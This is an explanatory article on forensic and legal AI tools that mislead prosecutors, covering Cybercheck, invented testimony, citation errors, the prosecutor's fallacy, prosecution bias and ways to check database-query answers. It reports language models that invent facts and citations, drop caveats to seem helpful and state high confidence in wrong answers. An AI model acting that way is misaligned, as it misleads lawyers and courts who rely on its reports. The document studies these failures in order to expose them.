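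WIRED's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) describes an investigation into a fatal shooting in Akron, Ohio, on 2 August 2020. A police employee apparently entered the date into Cybercheck as 20 August by mistake. Cybercheck placed the suspect, Phillip Mendoza, at the scene on that date with a stated accuracy of 93.13%. A later report gave the correct date but the same time of day, wireless devices and accuracy figure. The company behind Cybercheck stands by both reports and says it isn't uncommon to find the same profile and device at a location on different dates. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* reports that a forensics company that reviewed the evidence called such an exact repeat implausible. Two days before a hearing on the reports' reliability, prosecutors decided not to use them. Mendoza later pleaded guilty, but his plea doesn't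 explain the matching details in the two reports.

Nobody could check how the software had reached either result. Mosher testified that the software didn't record where its data came from, how it connected those data or how it calculated its accuracy figures. He also said that a skilled investigator could reproduce the findings from public sources. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, reviewed reports for WIRED with a team of researchers and thought this highly unlikely. Finding out when a device contacted a wireless network requires access to the device, the network's logs or the signal itself, and none of these is public.

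Mosher testified that only one of about 2,900 location searches had turned out wrong, but several users reported problems. An official at Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation wrote to the company that, according to the email provider, an address in one report had never existed. In Texas, prosecutors abandoned a report with a stated accuracy of 97.25% after nobody could locate the printer it named. However, police in Aurora, Colorado, found Cybercheck helpful in two of five cases, and the chief counsel to the Akron area's prosecutor said that, in the cases that went to trial, some of its findings matched what detectives had found. Agreement with known facts is some evidence that a tool works, but these examples are too few to support an accuracy figure above 90%.

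In *State of Ohio v. Javion D. Rankin*, the prosecutors told the court that they too had been unable to obtain Cybercheck's algorithms, and the trial judge excluded its report. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2024 because the judge had done his own internet research, and sent the question back without deciding whether Cybercheck was reliable. *An AI tool used in thousands of criminal cases* (Stelloh, 2024), an NBC News investigation reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that a New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors hadn't shown it to be reliable or well accepted. In two Ohio murder trials, however, the defence didn't challenge the Cybercheck reports, and an appeals court upheld the convictions.

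### Whether a language model notices the error

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested whether language models catch a software security tool's mistakes when they read its results. The researchers gave models short pieces of C and C++ code and asked whether each contained a security flaw. In most tests, the models also received notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it and lists the safety checks that are present or missing. The study used 916 pairs of flawed and repaired code and 11 model configurations, for a total of 16,572 audits.

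Some of the notes were false. A false assurance described flawed code as containing the check it lacked, and a false alarm described repaired code as lacking a check. The models were given the code and could have tested either claim against it.

True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in the two configurations tested. False assurances had a larger, harmful effect. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes about the relevant code and 64% with false assurances, and two other models lost 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce any model's accuracy. They improved deepseek-chat's recognition of repaired code from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the check in response to the alarm.

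Liu and Gao also measured how far each kind of false note moved the models' verdicts:

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true notes)]

The first bracket covers flawed code and the second covers repaired code. Zero means a model follows both kinds of false note equally, and a positive number means it follows assurances more. After developing the measure on four configurations, the researchers tested seven new models and found an average of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

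The models often failed to check claims. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually detect both.

Changing the instructions helped much less reliably than making the check a separate step:

| Change | Model | Flaws found despite false assurances |
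|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify, original code | deepseek-chat | 64% → 82% |
| The same change, new code | deepseek-chat | 38% → 45%, not statistically significant |
| Check claims separately and show which ones the code contradicts, new code | deepseek-chat | 54% → 66% |
| The same change, new code | qwen-plus | 78% → 84%, not statistically significant |

Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note made no difference. Removing all assurances didn't help either, and it made deepseek-chat miss more flaws when the notes were true. Leaving out the refuted claims worked less well than showing the model they were wrong.

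The researchers invented the false notes, and all the models came from four Chinese companies, so the percentages may not apply to a forensic product built on another model. But a model that answers questions about a phone can be in a weaker position than the models in this study, which could read the code. It may receive only the records that the tool has already decoded, and then it can't detect a call that the tool missed or an error radius that the tool left out.

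The model is therefore not an independent check on the tool. If the forensic software wrongly reports that it decoded every messaging app, and the model repeats this in its answer, the prosecutor still has no evidence for the claim beyond the software's own report.

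## Turning results into a written answer

Suppose the software in the robbery case has made no mistakes so far. It has found all four contacts between A and B in the week before the robbery, and it gives the language model the location fix with its 1,500-metre radius. It has also found an entry in A's calendar for 16 May, "Help B move flat, 8 p.m." The model must now condense these records into a few sentences, and it can still mislead the prosecutor.

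| Error | What the model writes | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "A and B discussed the plan by phone on 12 May." | A 94-second call, with no record of what they said |
| Omission | An accurate list of the four contacts | The four contacts and the calendar entry |
| Loss of uncertainty | "A's phone was at the shop at 9 p.m." | A location fix with a radius of 1,500 metres |
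| Unsupported citation | "B confirmed the robbery," with a link to B's message of 14 May | "Still on for Saturday?" |
| Slant | "Three days before the robbery, A asked B to get a van. Fifty minutes before it, he told B he was outside. His calendar also mentions a move." | The same facts, plus the time of the move and B's part in it |

Following the links would expose the invented conversation and the unsupported citation, but not the omission, because the answer has no link to the calendar entry. The slanted version is the hardest to fault because every statement in it is true. But it describes when both messages were sent relative to the robbery and leaves out that A was due to help B move at 8 p.m., which could explain both the van and the message "Outside now" at 8:10.

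### Invented testimony in a New Mexico appeal

In 2025, a New Mexico court sentenced Oscar Renee Sandoval to life in prison for murdering the mother of his children. Stephen Aarons, his appeal lawyer, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials. He told the state's supreme court that he had expected "a bulletproof summary". According to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, the brief he filed contained made-up witnesses and police testimony. The court also asked him to explain apparently fictional statements that the gunman had worn dark pants and a white shirt.

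On 9 September 2026, the court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to the attorney disciplinary board. Aarons called it an honest mistake and said he hadn't understood the degree to which AI could invent facts. A public defender had taken over the appeal a week earlier.

Most lawyers whom courts have disciplined over AI filed invented case citations or misquoted the law, which anyone with access to a legal database can check. Testimony is harder for an outsider to check because it appears only in the trial record. But Aarons had a transcript, and searching it for the witnesses' names would probably have revealed the problem in minutes.

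His case also shows that a model given the source material can still write a summary that departs from it. The case is not evidence of how often this happens, because nobody knows how many lawyers have had trials summarised without incident.

### Error rates in legal research

In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked publicly available language models questions about US federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that the models' rate of *hallucination*, or false content presented as fact, ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

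Commercial legal research products retrieve material from a legal database before they answer. Researchers at Stanford University tested several of these products and reported in 2024 that between 17% and 33% of answers were incorrect or unsupported, depending on the product. These error rates were much lower than those of a model answering without retrieval, but much higher than some vendors had promised.

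Models have improved a great deal since both studies, so neither set of figures can be taken as the error rate of a current product. But errors still reach the courts, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that prominent law firms filed hallucinated material as recently as April 2026. It also suggests that people without legal training may get worse answers than lawyers, because a model may build its answer on a mistaken legal premise in the question.

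*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three general-purpose assistants that lawyers and law students use for legal questions: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and Perplexity, which searches the web before answering. The tests, run in early 2026, used 60 contract disputes adapted from Indian cases, with names, dates and places removed. For each dispute, the assistant had to give a verdict, the statute it relied on and its confidence from 1 to 10.

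ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 6.7% of the disputes, Perplexity in 15% and Meta AI in 31.7%. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1, so a lawyer could hardly have used its scores to decide which answers to check.

ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI got 80–100% right on settled questions, such as whether the parties had formed a contract. They did worse on ten disputes about specific performance, an order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. India changed the law on this in 2018. ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. John and colleagues suspect that the many judgments from before the change outweigh the newer law in the models' training data, but they could not examine the models to check.

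The test has some weaknesses. Each assistant had to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have raised its confidence. Part of the law was also unsettled, because India's Supreme Court had withdrawn its own 2022 ruling on whether the change covered older contracts. ChatGPT's 6.7% error rate represents only four wrong verdicts in 60 disputes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The drop on recently changed law is still a useful warning. An answer that states the old rule will look well supported because decades of judgments support it.

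### Citations that don't support the answer

A citation is useful if the source exists, the answer drew on it, and it supports the claim. Researchers can automate the first two checks fairly easily. The third takes more work because somebody has to read the source and compare it with the claim.

In *ForensicLLM*, Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) built a small language model to answer questions about digital forensics, such as where an iPhone stores WhatsApp messages. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, and trained it further on questions and answers drawn mainly from 1,082 research papers. The finished model uses retrieval-augmented generation and cites a source in its answers.

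The researchers then tested it on 2,244 questions:

| Citation in the answer | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Title and authors match a supplied passage | 1,823 | 81.2% |
| Only the title or only the authors match | 120 | 5.3% |
| No match with any supplied passage | 300 | 13.4% |
| No citation | 1 | under 0.1% |

Adding the first two rows gives the 86.6% accuracy in source attribution that the researchers report. Some of the 300 unmatched citations may refer to real papers in the model's training data. But a reader would assume that the answer came from the cited source, and in those cases the software hadn't given the model that source.

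To produce the 86.6% figure, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the names and titles in each answer with those of the supplied passages, and they checked a random sample by hand. An answer that cited the right paper but misstated its findings still counted as correct, so the share of answers with a citation that supports the claim is probably lower.

Sharma and colleagues also asked 32 people, mostly forensic researchers and practitioners, to put questions to the model and to two simpler versions of it. In ten comments, participants said they couldn't find cited papers online. Another participant wrote that an answer was technically wrong because the cited paper had described the forensic tool incorrectly, so the answer was false even though it matched its source. Many participants gave neutral ratings for citations, which the researchers attribute to a reluctance to look up the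 papers. Citations can affect how much people trust an answer even when nobody looks them up.

Participants with more than six years' experience in digital forensics rated the specialised model's answers more harshly than less experienced participants did. The less experienced group generally found the answers more relevant and felt they had learned more. This is awkward for a tool meant to help non-experts, because the people less able to spot a mistake were more satisfied.

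### When the caveats disappear

A model that can identify weak evidence may still not mention the weakness in its answer. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six business scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. Each scenario contained a correlation but too little evidence to show causation. In half of the 480 trials, Okumura asked the model to scrutinise the evidence as an academic would, and in the other half to give practical advice based on the same evidence.

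The models, all from 2026, were OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the model, 91.7–100% of the academic answers included a warning against drawing a causal conclusion, compared with only 6.7–18.3% of the practical answers. When the practical prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or an explanation to justify one, only one of 200 answers included the warning.

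Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical answers "from the perspective of causal relationships". This restored the caution in 71.4–100% of cases, so the models could usually recognise the problem. However, the follow-up question directed them to the problem, and a lawyer who doesn't know what is wrong with a piece of evidence won't know which follow-up to ask.

The scenarios did not involve criminal cases, so the percentages may not carry over to them. But lawyers ask for both kinds of answer. Asking "What can this location record establish?" is more likely to produce a discussion of the 1,500-metre radius than asking the tool to "Draft the paragraph placing A at the scene". The drafted paragraph may sound confident and omit the radius, and a prosecutor who sees only that paragraph may never learn about it.

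### The prosecutor's fallacy

Statistical evidence is especially easy to misstate, because the correct sentence and the wrong one can differ by only a few words. Suppose police recover a partial DNA profile from the shop's till and it matches A. The laboratory reports that this match is 1,000 times more probable if A is the source than if an unrelated person is. The figure is called a *likelihood ratio*:

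likelihood ratio = P(match | A is the source) / P(match | an unrelated person is the source)

The vertical bar means "if". The ratio compares how well two explanations account for the match. It doesn't give the probability that A is the source, which also depends on how many other people could have left the DNA.

Suppose that, before the test, 10,000 other people were each just as likely as A to be the source. The odds on A were then 1 to 10,000. To update them, multiply by the likelihood ratio:

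odds after the match = 1,000 × (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 10

Odds of 1 to 10 mean one chance in eleven, or a probability of about 9%. Counting people may make this clearer. If the true source is certain to match and one unrelated person in 1,000 matches by chance, about ten of the 10,000 other people will also match, so A is one of about eleven people who match.

The match is still powerful evidence, since it raised the probability from 0.01% to 9%. If other evidence had already narrowed the alternatives to ten people, the same match would give odds of 100 to 1, or a probability of 99%. The laboratory can't choose between these figures, because it doesn't know the rest of the case.

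A model that summarises the laboratory's report could write either of these sentences:

- **Correct:** "The match is 1,000 times more probable if A is the source than if an unrelated person is."
- **Wrong:** "It is 1,000 times more probable that A is the source than that an unrelated person is."

The second sentence puts the probability that A is the source at 99.9%, when in this example it is 9%. This mistake, called the *prosecutor's fallacy*, treats the probability of the evidence given an explanation as the probability of the explanation given the evidence.

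The numbers in the example are plausible. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* describes a search of a national ballistics database in which 100,000 guns are equally likely to have fired a bullet. Even a likelihood ratio of 10,000 for one of those guns gives odds of only 1 to 10 that it fired the bullet.

SWGDAM's *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* (2025) sets out standard wording for forensic scientists to use when reporting these ratios. SWGDAM is a working group of DNA specialists that advises the FBI. In its model sentence, the laboratory reports that the DNA results are a given number of times more likely "if they originated from" the named person and, in a mixed sample, an unknown person. The guidelines also include a verbal scale, on which a ratio of 1,000 counts as "moderate support", and state that laboratories should never give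 the words without the number.

A summary can lose careful wording about the strength of evidence without containing an obvious error. It might turn "moderate support" into "a strong match", or omit the likelihood ratio. SWGDAM's guidelines use "limited" rather than "weak" for low likelihood ratios, because some readers take weak evidence for one side to be strong evidence for the other. A model could easily replace "limited" with "weak" when simplifying the text.

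It is still unclear how often current language models commit the prosecutor's fallacy when they summarise laboratory reports. Good results on probability problems wouldn't settle this, because a model can make the mistake without calculating anything, by shortening a correct sentence badly.

### A default towards prosecution

Slant in a summary can come from the source documents. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) gives the example of police statements that blame the victim, which a model may repeat in its own text. Slant can also come from the model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) looked for this by having a model write more than 140,000 legal memos.

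The researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and 20 real police reports of arrests for shoplifting and drug offences. They made 30 copies of each report, each stating the suspect's race and giving him a different name. Half the names were typical of Black men and half of white men. They also wrote a second version of each report with a legal flaw. Eight of these flaws were minor, such as a small procedural error. Four were moderate and could make evidence unreliable or inadmissible, and eight were severe enough to undermine the case.

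Four prompts presented the user as a prosecutor or a defence lawyer and gave either short or detailed instructions. The researchers ran every combination 30 times. Each memo came with a score for how strongly the model recommended filing charges, and they treated anything above 50 out of 100 as a recommendation to prosecute. Their statistical analysis implies roughly these average scores:

| Prompt | No added flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
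|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, defence lawyer | 74 | 68 | 39 |
| Detailed, prosecutor | 80 | 74 | 49 |
| Short, defence lawyer | 85 | 83 | 70 |
| Short, prosecutor | 88 | 85 | 60 |

The suspect's race changed the score by less than half a point. The model recommended prosecution for a pupil who had a marijuana vape at school, and for someone accused of shoplifting $13 of goods. In one case, officers had stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers, then searched him and found one or two grams of crack cocaine. The search was probably unlawful, but the memo stressed the seriousness of the offence and the public interest in prosecuting drug crime. Another memo, for a defence lawyer, predicted charges for cocaine possession but acknowledged that the substance hadn't tested positive for cocaine.

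The model did better with blatant problems, recommending dismissal when a report stated that police had misidentified the suspects. It mentioned some other flaws but gave them little weight, and it still recommended prosecution in 36% of the memos that mentioned a legal problem. That figure is rough because the researchers identified these memos by searching for words such as "footage" and "accused", which can also appear in a memo about a sound case.

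Some of the other findings are weaker than they appear. The defence prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score there may be a reasonable forecast rather than a failure to take the defendant's side. The short and detailed prompts used different scales and offered different alternatives to charging, so it is hard to attribute the gap between them to the amount of detail. Whether a score of 74 is too high depends on the office. Pulvino and colleagues point out that many offices decline or divert minor cases like these, but others prosecute them.

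The small effect of the moderate flaws is much harder to explain away, because it comes from comparing the same police report with and without the flaw and so doesn't depend on how strict an office is. A problem that could keep key evidence out of court lowered the average score by only two to six points. A prosecutor who relied on such a memo could easily miss a reason to drop the case.

The researchers suggest that the model learned this tendency from its training data. Police and prosecutors publish far more about criminal cases than defence lawyers do, and over 90% of US convictions come from guilty pleas, which leave little written argument for the defence. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

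GPT-3.5-Turbo was several generations out of date when the article appeared, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a current model. Pulvino and colleagues expect newer models to reason better about the law but to have biases of their own. Their results can't show which way a current product is biased.

A related study, *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026), found that models can err towards guilt or towards acquittal, depending on the setup. Jeong and Lee asked small models from 2024 to predict verdicts from the facts in criminal judgments. One system, which other researchers had trained partly on invented acquittals, wrongly predicted guilt in 83% of about 3,400 real South Korean acquittals. On a different set of cases, a model with plain instructions erred more often towards acquittal. It predicted acquittal for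 70% of the guilty defendants and guilt for 30% of the innocent ones.

Jeong and Lee also gave the same model a second role, arguing for the defence at each stage before the verdict. On the South Korean acquittals, this reduced wrong predictions of guilt to 17%. On the other set, adding the defence role to otherwise similar instructions cut wrongful convictions from 53% to 11% but raised wrongful acquittals from 4% to 34%. Asking a model to argue the other side can bring out points that a one-sided memo omits, but it can also slant the answer the other way.

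## Checking an answer without specialist training

A prosecutor who can't read a database query can still check an answer. In increasing order of effort, she can open the records it cites, ask what the software searched for, reword the question, look for an item she knows is on the phone, sample what the search left out, or ask an examiner. Opening a record takes seconds, while asking an examiner can mean joining the queue that the interface was supposed to avoid. Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era*, call the time and effort of assessing an output its *verification cost*, and note that it can affect whether people rely on the output appropriately.

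### Opening the cited records

A prosecutor who opens every cited record catches invented content, such as the phone conversation about "the plan" in the robbery case, as well as misquotations, wrong names and dates, and citations that don't support the claim. She should also read the messages before and after the cited one, since a man who proposes a meeting in one message may cancel it a few lines later.

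This check can't correct a mistake in the record itself. If the forensic software attached a recovered message to the wrong sender, the prosecutor will see the same wrong sender when she opens the record. The check also doesn't help with most answers of "no", because they usually cite no record. When the software wrongly reported that A hadn't contacted B in the week before the robbery, it gave her nothing to open.

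### Why reading an answer never reveals an omission

Two phones could record the same four contacts between A and B, but only one might also have the calendar entry "Help B move flat, 8 p.m." If the software overlooks that entry, it can write identical answers for both phones. The prosecutor therefore can't tell whether something is missing from an answer just by reading it carefully.

The answer may still make her suspicious, because B's message "Still on for Saturday?" implies an earlier arrangement and she might wonder where they made it. But A and B could have made it in person, and the answer would read the same either way. She has to go back to the phone to find out.

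*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) makes the same argument about legal drafting, where a draft that omits a controlling case shows no sign of the omission. Williams concludes that finding an omission requires redoing the work the tool was meant to do. Redoing all of it would defeat the tool's purpose, but the prosecutor can redo a small part.

### Asking what the software searched for

The prosecutor can ask the interface to state its query and every filter in plain words. For the wrong "no" in the robbery case, an accurate description would be "Count the messages from 0101 to 0102 between 9 p.m. on 9 May and 9 p.m. on 16 May." She doesn't need SQL to see that this leaves out calls and B's messages to A. If she knows that B has a second phone, she will also see that its number is missing. But she won't see that the database stores times in UTC, because the time appears as 9 p.m.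 in both the query and the description, so she has to ask about the time zone separately.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) points out that the arithmetic is usually correct even when the software has counted the wrong thing, so this check is worth making.

The description of a query has to be generated from the query that ran. If a language model writes it freely, the model may describe what the query was meant to do ("I looked for any contact between A and B") instead of what it did. *SQLucid* (Tian, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by translating each part of the query into English by fixed rules. In the paper's example, a user asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022, and one step of the explanation reads "Keep the records where month is January." Someone who has never seen SQL can tell that the query covers only January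 instead of the whole quarter, and that no step mentions the year.

A description of a query can be accurate even when the query doesn't fit the data. When one of SQLucid's developers tried the tool on 100 tasks, one failure was a search for people whose citizenship was "French", which the database recorded as "France". The description matched the question, so only looking at the data would reveal the mistake.

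If the interface uses similarity search, it may have no filters to report. The prosecutor should then ask how many passages it fetched and whether it dropped any that scored below a minimum. This kind of search can't establish that the answer to a question is no.

### Rewording the question

She could replace "Did A contact B in the week before the robbery?" with "List every call and message between A and B, in either direction, from 9 to 16 May." The software would probably search both tables in both directions and find the call of 12 May and B's message of 14 May. The two answers conflict, so she knows that at least one is wrong. But the second answer would still miss "Can you get the van?", which went to B's other phone, and might miss "Outside now", which the database dates to 17 May. Rewording catches errors that depend on how she asked, but not errors caused by a fact the software lacks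 or data it misread.

Getting the same answer to a reworded question is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because a program can make the same mistake each time. *GLARE* (2026) reports that an interface built on a small language model gave the same result for 94.1% of 791 reworded questions. A crude pattern-matching program scored 95.0% on the same measure, although it was much less accurate when the rewording used synonyms.

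If a prosecutor rewords a question and gets a different answer, the disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to reword factual questions without changing their meaning. Some of its rewordings led other models to give wrong answers. Larger models made fewer of these mistakes but still made some. The prosecutor's second answer may therefore be the worse one, so she has to check the records to find out.

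Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, measured a related signal by having a model write eight queries for the same question, without rewording it, and checking how far they agreed. The score for each signal is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect:

| Signal | Score |
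|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| The eight queries agree | 0.61–0.68, depending on the measure |
| Another model judges the query correct | 0.72–0.78, depending on the model |
| Two companies' models judge it together | 0.82 |

The model that wrote the queries, GPT-4o-mini, is old and got only 45% of them right, so the scores may differ for current products. Even so, the first row is a reason not to take a full page of results as a sign that the search worked.

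*ReToolSQL* (2026) chooses among 16 queries by their most common result, as Thinking Machines did, because right queries tend to return the same result and wrong ones different results. A vote can pick the best of the 16 without showing that it is right, so this is consistent with Richardson's finding.

Asking the software whether it is sure helps even less. When Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review and revise its own queries, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, but the model then reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the revised queries.

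### Looking for something known to be there

Suppose the police also have B's phone, which shows that A's message "Outside now" arrived at 8:10 p.m. on 16 May. The prosecutor can repeat her original question about A's phone, this time asking for a list of contacts, and look for that message. If it isn't there, the search has missed at least one message. In this case, the check exposes the time-zone fault, which the plain-words description didn't show. In other cases, it could expose an undecoded app or a phone number that the software never linked to its owner.

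She should check whether her original search returns the message "Outside now". Just searching for those words isn't enough, because the software might find them easily even though the query behind her original answer stopped too early. The known item should also come from somewhere other than the interface, such as a witness's screenshot or a phone bill, because if she found it with the tool, she already knows the tool can find it.

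Finding the item shows only that the search can return items like it. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) describes tasks that researchers gave to 22 analysts. In one, an AI assistant asked for the top five rated Nivea products had missed those listed under "Nivea Men". A user who tested that search with an ordinary Nivea cream would have concluded that it worked. The prosecutor should therefore try items of different kinds, such as a call, a deleted message, a voice note and a message in slang.

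The analysts often focused more on what the assistant had done than on whether the data made sense. This is natural, but "select the Nivea products and sort them by rating" sounds like a correct procedure, and only someone who looks at the data can see that products are missing.

### How well people catch a wrong query

Seeing a query, or a description of one, helps users only if they notice its errors. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) randomly assigned 20 people who knew SQL to answer 12 questions either through a natural-language interface or by writing the SQL themselves. The interface displayed each query and let users edit it before running it.

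| | Natural-language interface | SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Wrong answers that ran normally and looked plausible | 34 of 65 | 26 of 43 |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

In the researchers' main analysis, which reduces the influence of a few very slow answers, people worked 31% faster with the interface. The difference in accuracy is less certain. If the interface had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). The 95% confidence interval runs from 39 percentage points worse with the interface to 2 points better. Part of the gap comes from one participant, for whom the system timed out on 11 of 12 questions. Without that person, the scores are 50% with the interface and 64% without it (p = 0.14). The experiment provides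 no evidence that the interface made people more accurate, and the interface may have made them much less accurate.

One question was how many authors in a database were named Adam. Four of the ten interface users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams. It returned 39 instead of 21. Both numbers are believable, and nothing on the screen suggested that the query had counted surnames.

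Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether they were right. Eleven participants recorded usable commentary as they worked, and four of them used the interface. These four were wrong on 10 of the 23 questions where they said something positive, such as "the query given by the AI is correct". Confusion was a better guide, as they got 31% of questions right when they sounded confused and 67% when they didn't. The samples are small, but the pattern was the same for people writing SQL by hand, who got 57% right when confused and 88% otherwise.

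The experiment has other limits. Each question came with a hint naming the relevant columns, which a prosecutor wouldn't have. The databases were small and tidy, the model was the older GPT-4o, and participants received $100 regardless of how many answers they got right. Most importantly for prosecutors, all the participants knew SQL, so they could read the query, and they still missed many errors. People who can't read it might do worse, or might gain more because they couldn't have written a query at all.

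The first version of the paper reported the opposite result, with 75% correct using the interface and 50% by hand. Ipeirotis and Zheng later found they couldn't trace those figures to graded answers, so they regraded every submission by running it against the database. They also published the data, which makes the current figures much more credible than the old ones. Anyone who cites the experiment as evidence that such interfaces improve accuracy is probably relying on the first version.

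Other experiments did include people who didn't know SQL. NaLIR, an interface from 2014, showed users its interpretation of a question in English and, if the question was ambiguous, let them choose from up to five interpretations. Fourteen people with little knowledge of query languages completed 88 of 98 tasks with it, compared with 56 of 98 on a website where they could find the same kinds of answers by clicking.

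That result shows that typing a question can be easier than browsing, but a third condition is more relevant to checking answers. When NaLIR ran its most likely interpretation of a question without consulting the user, people completed only 64 of 98 tasks. They noticed only seven of their failures, five because the result was empty. Most of the wrong answers they accepted were totals and counts, which they had no way to check. With the explanations and choices, they accepted only four wrong answers. Everyone used the version without choices first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

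In the test of SQLucid, 30 people, 15 of whom had never used SQL, tried three interfaces built on the same model. The model's first query was right about half the time with each interface, so the final scores depended heavily on whether people could find and fix its mistakes. They got 85% of the tasks they completed right with SQLucid, 67% with DIY, which let them change parts of the query through drop-down menus, and 56% with MISP, which asked multiple-choice questions. With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL got 5.4 of 8 tasks right on average, close to the experts' 5.9.

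SQLucid also highlighted the data that each step referred to and displayed intermediate results. A smaller test with eight people suggests that these features weren't the main reason for its success. People got 81.6% right with only the written explanation, which they could edit, and 84.3% with all the features. The extra features mostly made people faster and more confident. But confidence can be misplaced. In the main test, users rated theirs at 6.4 out of 7, although 15% of the answers they submitted were wrong.

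Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, found no such benefit. They asked 26 people to repair incorrect queries, with one of three aids or by editing the SQL directly. Accuracy was 55% with no aid, 56% with DIY's step-by-step explanations, 60% with a diagram of the query and 53% with MISP's chatbot. These differences could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.82).

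The helpful aids showed people how the software had interpreted their question and let them correct it in ordinary words. Participants in Ning and colleagues' study could read DIY's explanation, but its menus only let them swap one item for another, and anything more required editing the SQL. They also had little help checking whether a repair had worked, and one said they trusted neither the tool's suggestions nor their own edits. MISP's chatbot proposed new queries without explaining them. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the experiments used different tasks and the developers of NaLIR and SQLucid tested their own systems. Ning and colleagues found that existing aids did worse on difficult queries than their developers' tests had suggested.

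The study's null result is less discouraging for a prosecutor than it looks, because she only has to notice that something is wrong and stop, not repair the query. Most participants said the step-by-step explanation was good for finding errors, though half said it was no use for fixing them. These are opinions, not a measured detection rate, but they support asking for the query in plain words.

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for people to check database queries without seeing them. When several queries might answer a question, the software built a database of no more than 30 records on which the queries gave different results. People then chose the right result. For example, one question asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. In the small database, Alice Jones has a dog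 and Alice Smith has a cat. A faulty query that matches students only by first name returns "Alice", which anyone can see is wrong because neither student has both pets.

Eleven non-programmers used this method on 240 questions. Their pooled choices identified the right query 75% of the time, matching the accuracy of database experts who had written queries for the same questions. The model's first choice was right 59% of the time. One prosecutor working alone might do worse than a pooled group, and the method fails if none of the candidate queries is right. But a forensic product could use the same idea by showing prosecutors questions they can answer without any training, such as "If A called B's second phone, should that count as contact?"

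A general chatbot can also help people understand a query. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 16 people tried to correct difficult queries. Participants finished 32 of 43 tasks with ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and 5 of 16 with only a search engine. A finished task wasn't necessarily correct, and all the participants knew some SQL. Nearly three quarters of their requests were for an explanation or help with a limited step, not for the whole diagnosis or repair. A prosecutor could ask a chatbot to explain a query too, if her office permits it and she doesn't paste evidence into a public service.

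### Sampling what the search left out

Suppose a seized phone holds 20,000 messages. A prosecutor searches it for messages about drug deals, and the software flags 400. She reads them all and finds that 320 are relevant, so the search's precision is 320 / 400, or 80%. Its recall depends on how many relevant messages are among the other 19,600, which nobody has read.

She draws 300 of those at random, reads them and finds nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the 19,600 messages were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 without finding one would be about:

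(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If 1% of the unflagged messages were relevant, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If more were relevant, the chance would be even lower. Someone who finds none in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the unflagged messages are relevant. For any sample with no relevant messages, dividing 3 by the number of messages sampled gives the approximate upper limit.

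One per cent of 19,600 is 196 messages. In the worst case consistent with her sample, the search found 320 relevant messages and missed 196:

recall ≥ 320 / (320 + 196) = 62%

The true recall may be much higher, even 100%, but a clean sample of 300 can't show that. The table gives the limits for other samples.

| Messages sampled | Relevant messages found | Upper limit on missed messages | Recall is at least |
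|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 196 | 62% |
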